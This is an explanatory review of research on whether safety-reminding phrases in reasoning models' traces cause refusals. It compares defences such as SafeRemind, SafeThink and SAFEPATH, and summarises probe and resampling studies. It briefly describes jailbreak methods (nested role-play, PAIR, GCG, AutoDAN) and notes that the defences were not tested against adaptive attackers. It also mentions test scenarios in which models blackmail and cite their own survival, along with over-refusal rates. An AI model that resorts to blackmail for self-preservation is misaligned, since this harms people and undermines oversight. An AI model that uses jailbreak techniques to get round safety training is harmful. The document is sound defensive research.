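# Do Safe-Reminding Phrases in Reasoning Traces Cause Models to Refuse Harmful Requests?

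## Safe-reminding phrases and what it means for them to protect

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, called the trace, before it gives its final answer. A special end-of-thinking marker separates the trace from the answer. Developers train models to work this way because the extra writing improves results on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues noted in *SafeChain* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 displays its trace, while OpenAI does not show the traces of its o-series models. Experiments that edit traces therefore mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

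A reasoning trace sometimes contains a sentence in which the model questions whether the request, or its own reasoning so far, is harmful. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) named such sentences safe-reminding phrases, or reminders for short. Suppose a user has forgotten the code of a small luggage padlock and asks how to open it. In its trace, the model might list the common kinds of padlock and then write, "Wait, could this be someone else's suitcase?" It might then reason that most people who ask have locked themselves out of their own bag, and explain in its answer how to find the code. It might instead politely refuse.

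Only the question in the middle is the reminder. A later sentence such as "I should not help with this" is a conclusion, and if conclusions counted as reminders, reminders would occur alongside refusals almost by definition.

In a chat model without a trace, any decision to refuse has to occur before the first word of the response. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the decision in a reasoning model can occur between the prompt and the trace, anywhere inside the trace, or between the trace and the answer. A reminder can affect the decision only if it appears before the decision is fully settled.

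Traces with reminders end in refusal more often. But a reminder protects only if the same trace would have been more likely to end in a harmful answer without it.

### How researchers score the outcome

The harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the final answer fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the final answer refuses. Neither rate is enough to judge a model on its own, since a model that refused everything would have a harmful-compliance rate of zero but be useless.

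Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how often four open-weight models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful requests and refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. The requests were deliberately hard. The harmful ones used wording meant to get around a model's safety training, and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming, so the figures don't show how often these models make these errors in ordinary use.

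Labelling thousands of answers per model by hand is too slow, so researchers use a guard classifier, a second model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, or as refusal or compliance. An older method searches the answer for stock phrases like "I'm sorry", but it works poorly on reasoning models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested both methods against 50 answers they had labelled by hand. The guard classifier agreed with the hand labels on 86% of answers and the phrase search on 68%. The phrase search also missed nearly two thirds of the refusals. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check on 272 answers, labelled for safety, and found 88.2% agreement for the guard and 70.2% for the phrase search. The guards still got roughly one answer in eight wrong, which is a good reason to distrust differences of a few percentage points. Ri and colleagues use four guards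 and, when they need a yes-or-no label, count an answer as a refusal only if at least three agree.

An answer can be labelled safe without being a refusal. On one set of harmful requests, Kim and colleagues' guard classifier labelled 75.0% of a small DeepSeek-R1 model's answers as safe, but only 33.5% of the answers contained a refusal keyword. Some of the difference probably comes from answers that offered harmless advice without refusing. The keyword list is also crude. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains "Hello!" or "illegal", so a harmful answer with a legal disclaimer can be counted as one.

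Refusals also vary in form. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with and without reasoning. The rate of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of them. In Qwen3-32B, though, the share of bare refusals fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. This shift did not occur in all four models, but it shows that a model can produce more ethical language without refusing noticeably more often.

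The most important scoring rule for a question about reminders is that the label must depend only on the final answer. Kim and colleagues discard the trace before scoring, as do Ri and colleagues. If the classifier also received the trace, a reminder could make it label the whole output a refusal, and the scoring itself would create a correlation between reminders and refusals.

### The early studies of DeepSeek-R1

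The question dates from early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning traces outsiders could read at length. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in these studies, which now matter mainly as history.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) judged R1's traces and answers separately. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), 33.2% of R1's answers were safe, but only 18.9% of its traces were. The gap was smaller on a broader benchmark, where 51.6% of answers and 48.5% of traces were safe. In one type of case, R1 worked through harmful methods in some detail in its trace, noted towards the end that they were illegal, and then refused in its answer.

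Zhou and colleagues also described a pattern that they called safety thinking. R1 refused when it concluded in its trace that the request was unsafe, and did not refuse when it concluded that the request was safe or never considered the question. They wrote that the thinking process "usually determines the safety of final completion". That is a causal claim, but their evidence showed only which traces went with which answers.

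Jiang and colleagues published a similar comparison of trace safety and answer safety in the same month, covering R1 and smaller related models. Their figures on one benchmark imply that a safe answer followed about 96% of safe traces and about 39% of unsafe ones. On a set of jailbreaks, the shares were 88% and 18%.

A safety reminder in the trace does not guarantee a safe answer. Zhou and colleagues show jailbreaks in which R1 identifies the danger in its trace but continues anyway, and others in which it drops its concern because of how the request is disguised. One risky response in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is a role-play about a robbery whose trace contains the line "Wait, this seems pretty dangerous and unethical". *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels every sentence in 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces and has a separate class for sentences that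 preserve safety. *Chain of Risk* calls an unsafe trace followed by a safe-looking answer a leak, and a benign-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer an escape.

None of this counts against the idea that reminders help, since a safeguard like a seat belt can help without working every time. Finding out whether reminders help requires comparing outcomes with and without them, but the obvious comparison is misleading.

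### Why reminders and refusals can go together anyway

The prompt is a confounder because it influences both the reasoning trace and the answer. The model is more likely to write a reminder, and more likely to refuse, when a request is blatant than when the same request is presented as a scene from a novel. Reminders and refusals will therefore be correlated across many traces, even if reminders have no effect on the answer.

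Consider an invented example in which reminders have no effect on refusal. Of 100 traces on blatant requests, 80 contain a reminder, and the refusal rate is 90% with or without one. Of another 100 traces on disguised requests, 10 contain a reminder, and the refusal rate is 20% with or without one.

| Requests | Traces with a reminder | Refusals among them | Traces without a reminder | Refusals among them |
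|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant (100) | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Disguised (100) | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Pooled (200) | 90 | 74 (82%) | 110 | 36 (33%) |

In the bottom row, refusal is almost 50 percentage points more common in traces with a reminder, but the entire gap comes from the mix of requests. Blatant requests account for 80 of the 90 traces with a reminder and only 20 of the 110 without one. Somebody who saw only the bottom row might conclude that self-questioning keeps the model safe.

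Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model refuses blatant requests without writing a reminder and writes reminders mainly on ambiguous requests, which it often answers. Pooling all the requests would then make reminders look useless or even harmful, even though each one lowered the chance of a bad answer.

Splitting the traces by type of request solves the problem in the table because there are only two types and the reader knows which is which. Real requests vary by degrees, and not only in how well they are disguised. A better method is to sample many traces from the same prompt and compare those that happen to contain a reminder with those that don't. But two traces from the same prompt can still differ before the reminder appears. One may have already spelled out what the instructions could be used for, while the other has started to plan the novel's opening scene. That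 earlier text can make both a reminder and a refusal more likely.

The remedy is to fix the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the trace up to a chosen point, and vary only what comes next. Resampling means generating many continuations from one prefix and comparing how they end.

There is good reason to take this worry seriously. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state (the numbers the network computes internally) at the first token of the trace, before any reminder could have appeared. The classifier distinguished eventual refusals from eventual compliance with up to 88% balanced accuracy, so the outcome is largely predictable from the prompt alone. Later text may still influence the outcome, but a raw correlation between reminders and refusals cannot show that it does.

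A reason can appear in a trace right before the act it seems to explain and have almost no effect on that act. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found an example outside refusal, in test scenarios where models resort to blackmail. The traces sometimes mention the model's own survival, which reads like a motive. When the researchers resampled until that content was gone from the trace, the rate of blackmail barely changed.

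### Three different causal questions

People who ask whether reminders work can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

People who ask whether safe-reminding phrases protect against harmful compliance may be asking about spontaneous reminders, which a model writes without intervention. The answer then depends on how often the same prefix would have ended in refusal if the model had written a different sentence at that point. That answer helps determine whether someone reading a trace should count a reminder as part of the reason for the refusal.

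Or they may be asking about inserted reminders, which an experimenter or a defence places in the trace. An inserted reminder can have a large effect where spontaneous ones have almost none. In the example above, the model writes most of its reminders on requests that it refuses nine times in ten anyway, so those reminders can add few refusals. A defence can insert the phrase into traces on disguised requests, where it can add many more. Inserted reminders can also have almost no effect where spontaneous ones have a large one, since an inserted phrase may be off-policy, meaning that the model was unlikely to write it at that point, and the model may ignore it.

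Deleting a single reminder does not show what would happen if the trace contained none. Macar and colleagues found that models often bring back a deleted idea, reworded, a few lines later, and they had to resample repeatedly to keep it out. A model that writes three reminders in a trace might also refuse just as often with any one of them removed, but far less often with all three removed. Testing each reminder separately would then miss their large combined effect. Yang and colleagues state that they have not tested whether removing ethical reasoning steps more generally would increase compliance.

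### Total effect and direct effect

Each of these questions needs one more choice, which is what happens after the phrase. The experimenter can let the trace continue to its natural end, or can close it on the spot with the end-of-thinking marker and force an answer. Write R for the share of refusals among many sampled answers. For a single reminder after a fixed prefix:

Total effect = R(prefix + reminder, trace continues) − R(prefix + a different sentence, trace continues)

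Direct effect = R(prefix + reminder, answer at once) − R(prefix, answer at once)

Suppose a model refuses 30% of the time when forced to answer at some point in a trace, and 32% of the time when forced to answer just after the reminder. The reminder's direct effect is 2 percentage points. Suppose also that when the model is allowed to keep reasoning, 70% of continuations end in refusal after the reminder, compared with 40% after other sentences. The total effect is then 30 points. In this example, the reminder affects refusal almost entirely through what the model writes next, perhaps a few lines on who could get hurt.

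The reverse pattern is just as possible. A reminder might make the model more likely to refuse if it answers immediately, but if the trace continues, the model may reason the concern away. Or it may raise the same concern a little later in traces without the reminder, which would shrink the difference between the two sets of traces.

Some experiments measure a sentence's total effect and others its direct effect, and this difference alone can make their results look contradictory. Macar and colleagues estimate the total effect by resampling the rest of the trace 100 times per sentence. Ri and colleagues estimate the direct effect at places where a trace swings between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the trace before and after the swing and sample 100 final answers from each cut. A direct effect near zero does not refute a claim about the total effect. Measuring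 the direct effect also puts the model in an unusual situation, since models seldom end their reasoning right after a question.

### Three views

Kim and colleagues hold that writing a reminder turns a trace that was heading for a harmful answer towards refusal. Ri and colleagues hold that the decision is largely settled before the visible trace begins, and that what looks like deliberation in the trace mostly accompanies that decision and does little to change it. Yang and colleagues hold that the trace and the hidden states both contribute to refusal, so altering only one of them overturns only some of the refusals.

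## The view that reminders steer models towards refusal

Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University make the fullest case that a reminder can turn a trace away from a harmful answer. They first counted reminders in the traces of one small model, then built a defence, SafeRemind, that writes a reminder into the trace while the model is still reasoning. The counts can only show a correlation, but SafeRemind intervenes on the trace, and it raised the share of safe answers in almost every test.

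### Counting reminders in 87 traces

The researchers gave the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They excluded 13 responses as abnormal. LlamaGuard3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled 49 of the remaining responses safe and 38 unsafe.

They then split each trace into paragraphs, and GPT-4.1 labelled each one Question, Safe, Harmful or Neutral. A Question paragraph contains a question about whether something might be unsafe, unethical or against policy, but no concrete harmful plan. A Safe paragraph contains a refusal or changes the request to avoid harm. A Harmful paragraph explores or develops the harmful request, and a Neutral paragraph only describes or organises. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

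| Paragraph label | Traces with safe answers (49) | Traces with unsafe answers (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 69 (15.1%) | 23 (4.4%) |
| Safe | 100 (21.9%) | 28 (5.4%) |
| Harmful | 177 (38.8%) | 421 (80.5%) |
| Neutral | 110 (24.1%) | 51 (9.8%) |
| All paragraphs | 456 | 523 |

Question paragraphs made up more than three times as large a share of traces with safe answers as of traces with unsafe answers. The 38 traces with unsafe answers still contained 23 of them, or about 0.6 per trace, compared with 1.4 per trace with safe answers. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they call these paragraphs "nearly absent" from unsafe responses.

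Much of the gap in shares comes from the Harmful paragraphs, which inflate the total in the unsafe group, with about 11 per trace compared with fewer than 4 in the safe group. Question paragraphs made up nearly the same share of the remaining paragraphs in both groups, 24.7% where the answer was safe and 22.5% where it was unsafe. The unsafe traces therefore differ mainly in how much harmful planning they contain, and much less in a lack of questions. Perhaps questions cut the planning short, as Kim and colleagues believe, or perhaps a model rarely produces questions once it has started to fulfil a request.

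The labelling rules probably widen the gap too. A paragraph that raises a concern and also sketches a harmful plan cannot count as a Question, and such mixed paragraphs are probably more common in traces that end in harmful answers. GPT-4.1 also labelled all the paragraphs of a trace together, so its labels for the middle paragraphs could depend on how the reasoning ended.

The order of the paragraphs is better evidence for the view. Question paragraphs were more likely than any other kind to be followed immediately by a Safe one, and Kim and colleagues describe them as a "cognitive brake". Harmful was also the most common label in the traces with safe answers. In at least some of those traces, therefore, the model began to work on the harmful request and then changed course, often right after writing a question.

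One published trace shows how hard it can be to separate questioning a request from moving towards a safe response. The request was for a social media campaign encouraging unprotected sex. The model first considered the audience and tone, in a paragraph that GPT-4.1 labelled Harmful. In the next paragraph, it mentioned infections and suggested that the campaign should perhaps educate people instead. GPT-4.1 labelled this paragraph a Question, although it already proposes a safe alternative. Another Question paragraph followed, and then a Safe one in which the model settled on a campaign about protection. If many Question paragraphs also propose safe alternatives, they precede Safe paragraphs partly because they already contain some of the decision.

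Kim and colleagues only hypothesize at this stage that reminders steer models towards refusal. They then try to make reminders appear when the model fails to write them.

### Entropy and "decision-locking"

To decide when to insert a reminder, the researchers looked at how confident the model was just before it wrote its own. They measured confidence by entropy. At each point in a trace, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), and the entropy of that distribution is

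H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.39 if the model splits the probability evenly between four tokens, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Kim and colleagues measured the entropy at the end of each paragraph, just before the first token of the next. It averaged 1.296 before Question paragraphs, 1.451 before Harmful ones, 1.482 before Safe ones and 1.549 before Neutral ones. The mean for the three other labels together was 1.473. A Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming equal spread, gave a p-value of 0.032. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats paragraphs as independent and many of them come from the same trace.

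The researchers concluded that a model corrects itself after it has committed to a path with high confidence, although they had expected people to assume that it does so when it is unsure. They call the moment of commitment a decision-locking point. On this account, the model would follow its path to the end, safe or unsafe, unless a reminder gave it a chance to change course.

The data give this account little support. The entropy before a Question paragraph measures uncertainty about that paragraph's first token, so a low value may only mean that the model assigned a high probability to a word like "Wait". The low entropy would then reflect how predictable the question was rather than the model's confidence in a harmful plan.

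The entropy values are not especially low either. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 1.296 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 3.7 tokens, compared with about 4.4 for the other paragraphs. Next-token entropy can also be high when a model is certain to refuse, since there are many ways to begin a refusal.

A decision is locked at a given prefix if nearly all the answers sampled from it are refusals or nearly all are compliant. Low next-token entropy alone cannot show that a prefix is locked. To find out whether it identifies locked prefixes, researchers would have to resample from points with low and high entropy and compare how mixed the answers are.

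SafeRemind inserts its reminder when the entropy falls below 0.5, equivalent to an even choice between about 1.6 tokens. That is far below the average of 1.296 before the model's own questions. Some of those questions may well have followed much lower values, since 1.296 is only an average. But the difference between averages of 1.296 and 1.473 gives no reason to choose 0.5. Kim and colleagues chose it because it worked well on harmful requests without causing too many refusals of harmless ones.

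They also tested whether low entropy mattered by reversing the rule and inserting the reminder only when entropy was above 0.5. LlamaGuard3 labelled 90.0% of the answers safe, the same share as with the original rule. Slightly more answers contained refusal keywords (85% compared with 82%), but the reversed rule also produced more refusals of harmless requests.

Results at other thresholds suggest a simpler explanation, that the safety scores depend on how many traces receive the phrase. There is little sign that inserting it when the model is confident matters in itself. The share of safe answers was 96% when the phrase could be inserted at any entropy below 2.0, but 57% when it could be inserted only above 2.0, barely more than the 53% without any defence. Few paragraph breaks are likely to have an entropy above 2.0, so the phrase probably entered few traces in the second case.

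The paper is inconsistent about what the trigger detects. In one place it treats low entropy as a sign of confident commitment, and in another it treats the same trigger as a sign of "latent internal conflict" between harmful intent and safety constraints. The main claim could still hold, because the phrase could change the model's answers even if the entropy account were entirely wrong.

### How SafeRemind works

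SafeRemind runs while the model is generating its trace and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

1. The model writes its trace one token at a time, as usual.
2. Each time the model ends a paragraph, SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the next token from probabilities that the model has already produced.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the trace does not yet contain an inserted reminder, SafeRemind adds one.
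4. The model continues from there, with the reminder in its context as if it had written the words itself.
5. When the model writes the end-of-thinking marker, it goes on to its answer.

The algorithm allows a set of phrases and several insertions per trace, but the main experiments insert one fixed phrase at most once. Kim and colleagues wrote the phrase by hand to resemble DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning.

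The reminder begins, "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" It then says that the model must not respond, and should explain why, if the request involves any of 14 kinds of content, including violent crimes, privacy violations and self-harm. Kim and colleagues added a final sentence warning that a disclaimer may not be enough, because models sometimes recognise that a request is harmful and then fulfil it with a disclaimer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the same failure.

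Only the opening question is strictly a reminder. The rest is closer to a safety policy with an order to obey it. The 14 kinds of content closely match the 14 categories LlamaGuard3 uses to classify harmful text, so the phrase more or less gives the model a list of what the scorer will penalise.

### What SafeRemind does to harmful requests

Kim and colleagues tested SafeRemind on five open-weight reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of answers that LlamaGuard3 labelled safe on two sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and the larger HarmBench.

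| Model | JailbreakBench, no defence | JailbreakBench, SafeRemind | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 53.0 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.0 | 98.0 | 57.5 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71.0 | 98.0 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.0 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 98.5 |
| AM-Thinking-v1 32B | 88.0 | 91.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |

The largest gain was 45.5 percentage points, for the 7B model on HarmBench. SafeChain, the fine-tuning method from Jiang and colleagues, brought the same model to only 70% on that benchmark, even though it retrains the model on thousands of safe traces.

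Kim and colleagues report that the improvement grows with model size. Within the DeepSeek family, SafeRemind eliminated 83% of the unsafe answers on HarmBench in the 7B model and all of them in the 32B model. The gain in percentage points shrank from 45.5 to 35.5 because the larger model gave fewer unsafe answers to begin with.

AM-Thinking-v1 gained the least. On the harmful requests in XSTest, a set that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, its share of safe answers fell from 88.5% to 85.0%. When a newer version of the guard scored the same answers, the share rose slightly, from 99.0% to 99.5%, so the fall may come from the choice of guard. Guards make enough errors that the model's 3-point gain on JailbreakBench is also weak evidence, but such errors can't easily explain a gain of 37 or 45 points.

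SafeRemind also held up when the requests came wrapped in jailbreaks. The researchers tried four methods on the 7B model:

- For DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested role-play, the share of safe answers rose from 62% to 97%.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the share rose from 68% to 91%.
- GCG adds a string of tokens that it finds using the model's internal gradients. The share rose from 57% to 90%.
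- AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the share rose from 44% to 88%.

However, the attackers built their prompts against the model without SafeRemind, so these figures don't show how SafeRemind would perform against an attacker who knew about the inserted phrase and tried to cancel its effect.

Two technical choices limit how precisely the scores apply to ordinary use. Kim and colleagues ran the models with 4-bit weights to save memory. This rounds the numbers inside the network very coarsely, which can change how a model behaves, although the rounding applied equally with and without the defence. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so each request has only one trace and one answer. The results therefore don't show whether a refusal was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than compliance.

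Greedy decoding does make it easier to tell whether the phrase causes refusals, though. With the same model, request and decoding rule, the runs with and without SafeRemind should be identical until the phrase is inserted, which removes the confounding that makes the paragraph counts hard to interpret. SafeRemind leaves a trace unchanged if the entropy never falls below 0.5, so the effect on the traces that did receive the phrase may be larger than the table shows.

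The experiment shows that inserting this text changes many answers from unsafe to safe. Because it compares the full text only with no insertion, it cannot separate the effect of the opening question, which reminds the model about harm, from the effect of being interrupted or told to refuse. The instructions probably matter a good deal, since reminders that the model composed for each request, without an order to refuse, helped much less. A spontaneous reminder rarely comes with a list of 14 prohibited categories, so its effect could be far smaller.

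### Short nudges in the first few steps

A second defence, SafeThink, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", which contains no list and no order to refuse. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested it on six open-weight reasoning models that take images as well as text.

SafeThink uses a guard to decide when to intervene. After the model generates each step of its trace, the guard scores the trace up to and including that step between −1 and 1. SafeThink keeps the step if the score is at least zero. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts the reminder phrase and has the model try again. The defence therefore combines two changes, discarding unsafe reasoning and adding a reminder.

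The attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, a set of text jailbreaks paired with images, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision on Hades, where the images themselves carry the attack. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of three responses contains harmful content in its trace or answer. SafeThink removes unsafe steps from the trace directly, so part of the improvement may reflect cleaner traces rather than safer answers.

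Ghosal and colleagues also tested filtering without the phrase. They had three models generate up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the one that the guard scored as safest. Even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold. With "Wait, think safely" inserted first, two candidates were enough to cross it. Filtering cannot help if the model almost never generates a safe step, and the phrase made safe steps much more common.

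The researchers interpret this as evidence that training for reasoning leaves a model's safe behaviour intact, but that jailbreaks make it very unlikely. Their lay summary for ICML 2026 describes the model's sense of right and wrong as "buried", not erased. This is a generous description of a shift in probabilities, but the experiment does support the idea that safe continuations were still available.

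They also compared different phrases, which helps answer the question SafeRemind leaves open. GPT-4 read unsafe traces and proposed short corrections, and the researchers measured how safe the reasoning steps were after each one. "Wait, think again" and "Let's rethink step by step again" left the reasoning below the safety threshold. Adding "safely" to the same phrases consistently raised it above the threshold, so an interruption was not enough without a mention of safety. This is close to the control needed to test the steering view, which is a different sentence in the same place. However, the comparison used the guard's score for the reasoning steps and did not measure the safety of the final answer.

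The steering view also predicts that a reminder's effect will last after the intervention stops, because the reminder has redirected the trace. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by allowing SafeThink to act only in the first few steps. In three combinations of model and test set, the attack success rate fell steeply within three steps, often within two, and further intervention added little. They conclude that early steps set the plan that later ones elaborate.

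The experiment shows that early steering is sufficient. It doesn't show that later steering would fail, because every version of the defence was active from the first step. It also doesn't show that one reminder is enough. In one published trace about hiding malicious code in a file, the model followed the first "Wait, think safely" with "perhaps as a metaphor for embedding a payload", and began to refuse only after the second reminder.

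### Reminders before the reasoning begins

If early steps matter most, a defence could place the reminder at the very start of the trace. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFEPATH* with an eight-token opening, "Let's think about safety first". In the main version, they fine-tuned models to begin the trace with these words on harmful requests. The training covered only the opening and did not constrain what the model wrote afterwards. A second version skipped the training and inserted the words at the start of every trace.

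Both versions reduced harmful answers. In the fine-tuned 8B DeepSeek model, the harmful score fell from 37.3% to 0% on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, and from 36.2% to 7.7% on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model may have learned more than a new opening line. The untrained version is therefore better evidence of the effect of the words themselves. Averaged over the two test sets, it lowered the harmful score of the 7B model from 45.3% to 18.5%, and it helped at all five sizes from 1.5B to 32B.

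The fine-tuned model also repeated the phrase later in its traces, although the researchers had trained it to write the phrase only at the start. It did so 0.22 times per trace on mathematics problems, 1.71 times on StrongReject and more than 8 times on requests that PAIR had rewritten. Yet the PAIR attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 0% for the StrongReject requests. The requests that drew more reminders also drew more harmful answers, probably because difficult attacks kept prompting the model to reconsider safety, and this difficulty hides the benefit of the phrase.

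Jeung and colleagues also tested the untrained reminder at the end of the trace. Harmful scores on StrongReject were lower with the reminder at the start than at the end, by 30.4 percentage points in the 7B model and 18.1 points in the 8B model. This fits the idea that a reminder works mainly by influencing the reasoning that follows it, since by the end of a trace no reasoning remains and any harmful plan is already written. But the reminder at the end was also worded differently ("Wait, lastly we need to think about safety"), so position may not account for the whole difference.

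Another of their comparisons is evidence against the view that these models need to reason their way to a refusal. When the researchers closed the trace immediately, so that the model answered without thinking, the 7B model's harmful score fell to 4.3%, well below the 18.5% with the reminder. Evidently the model did not need to reason to produce much of its safe behaviour, and the reminder restored only part of the safety lost through reasoning. That result does not hold for every model. In a comparison by Ghosal and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 44.0% without a defence, 31.1% with the thinking skipped, 31.8% with Jeung and colleagues' opening phrase and 5.3% with SafeThink.

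Reminding a model to behave safely is an older technique than reasoning traces. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed the user's request between two instructions to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. They tested this on 580 prompts, made by combining 58 jailbreaks with 10 malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% for ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, and neither wrote a reasoning trace in these tests.

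The exception was Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasised values in its training. The success rate of attacks on it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder works only if the model has already learned what it is being reminded of. Ghosal and colleagues make a similar argument about buried safe behaviour. Neither group compared models that differed only in safety training, and Vicuna differed from ChatGPT in many other ways, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that safety training made the difference.

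Researchers still use reminders in the prompt. In its first stage, *Self-Guard* (2026), a defence for reasoning models, wraps the request in almost the same sentences to make the model reflect on harm during its trace. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a safety reminder after the request lowered the jailbreak success rate from 96.0% to 30.5%.

These results are broader evidence that safety text changes answers, but they weaken the link to self-correction. A reminder in the prompt comes before the trace, so it cannot be correcting reasoning that has already gone wrong. SafeRemind's own phrase also worked when Kim and colleagues moved it into the prompt. Any clear safety instruction might therefore produce at least some of the same effect, wherever the model reads it.

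## The view that the decision comes before the reminder

A safety instruction can change a model's answers even if it comes before the reasoning trace. Ri and colleagues at Princeton University argue that, even without such an instruction, much of the decision to refuse or comply is made before the trace begins, so a reminder later in the trace seldom changes it.

The Princeton paper, published in June 2026, tests four open-weight models of moderate size (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on the 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests described earlier.

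### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, on the hidden state at the first token of each trace. To keep the probe simple, they compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers. The probe gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of refusal. They trained it on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every example once.

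They report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen trace that ended in refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen trace that ended in compliance. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was between 0.84 and 0.95 for the four models. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly different figures, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of about 90%, compared with 88% in the paper.

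A control given only text instead of the hidden state performed close to chance. The opening words of a trace reveal very little about whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two small DeepSeek-R1 models and found that the vast majority began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse.

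The probe must be using something closer to the model's own behaviour than just whether a request is harmful, because the models make so many errors. Qwen3-8B refused roughly 330 of the harmful requests and 170 of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests would therefore identify only two thirds of the model's refusals, and would wrongly predict refusal for more than two fifths of the requests the model fulfilled. Its balanced accuracy over the pooled requests would be about 60% for Qwen3-8B and about 65% for GPT-OSS-20B. The probe could still be using the model's estimate of how suspicious a request is.

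To find where in the text this signal arises, Ri and colleagues also measured how well the hidden states of refusals and compliant cases separate at each position. They used the distance between the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within each group. The separation rises towards the end of the prompt and is high just before the model starts to write. It then drops through the middle of the trace and rises again just before the answer. Five other models show the same drop and rise, including Qwen3-32B and two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

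The high point at the end of the prompt supports the view that the decision forms while the model reads the request. The valley is harder to interpret because the hidden state in the middle of a trace also depends on what the current sentence is about, which increases the spread within each group. The separation could therefore fall even if the model was as inclined to refuse as before.

### How much the rest of the trace can still change

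A probe's accuracy does not show how often the trace could have ended differently. For that, Ri and colleagues fixed part of a trace, sampled many continuations from that prefix and looked at how much the outcomes varied. They call this the continuation variance. If a share p of the continuations end in refusal, the variance of the outcome is

V = p(1 − p)

This is zero if every continuation ends the same way, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half end in refusal. Multiplying by four gives a scale from 0 to 1.

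Suppose a user asks how a character in a crime novel might forge a signature. With only the prompt fixed, 5 of 10 continuations end in refusal, so V is 0.25, or 1 on the longer scale. The model then begins its trace by writing that the scene needs to show the character's nerves but no working method. With those words fixed as well, 1 of 10 continuations ends in refusal, and V falls to 0.09, or 0.36 on the longer scale. The first few words of the trace have removed most of the uncertainty about the outcome.

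In the four models, the continuation variance was below 0.2 once the first 20% of the trace was fixed. Ri and colleagues call this very low and conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. Their description makes sense on the scale from 0 to 1, where 0.2 is equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5. Without the multiplication by four, 0.2 would mean a split of about 72 to 28, and the outcome would still be quite uncertain.

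They also compared each model's refusals with thinking on and off. They counted the requests for which thinking changed the majority outcome. To capture smaller shifts, they also counted any shift in the desired direction (more refusals of a harmful request or fewer of a harmless one) and calculated the average size of these shifts. By these measures, thinking did not improve the models' behaviour overall, although Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

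A related experiment varied the length of the trace. The researchers either cut the trace short and forced an answer, or blocked the end-of-thinking marker so that the model kept thinking. In most models, more thinking increased compliance with both harmful and harmless requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced compliance with harmful requests but increased refusals of harmless ones. Making a model think past its natural stopping point changed little.

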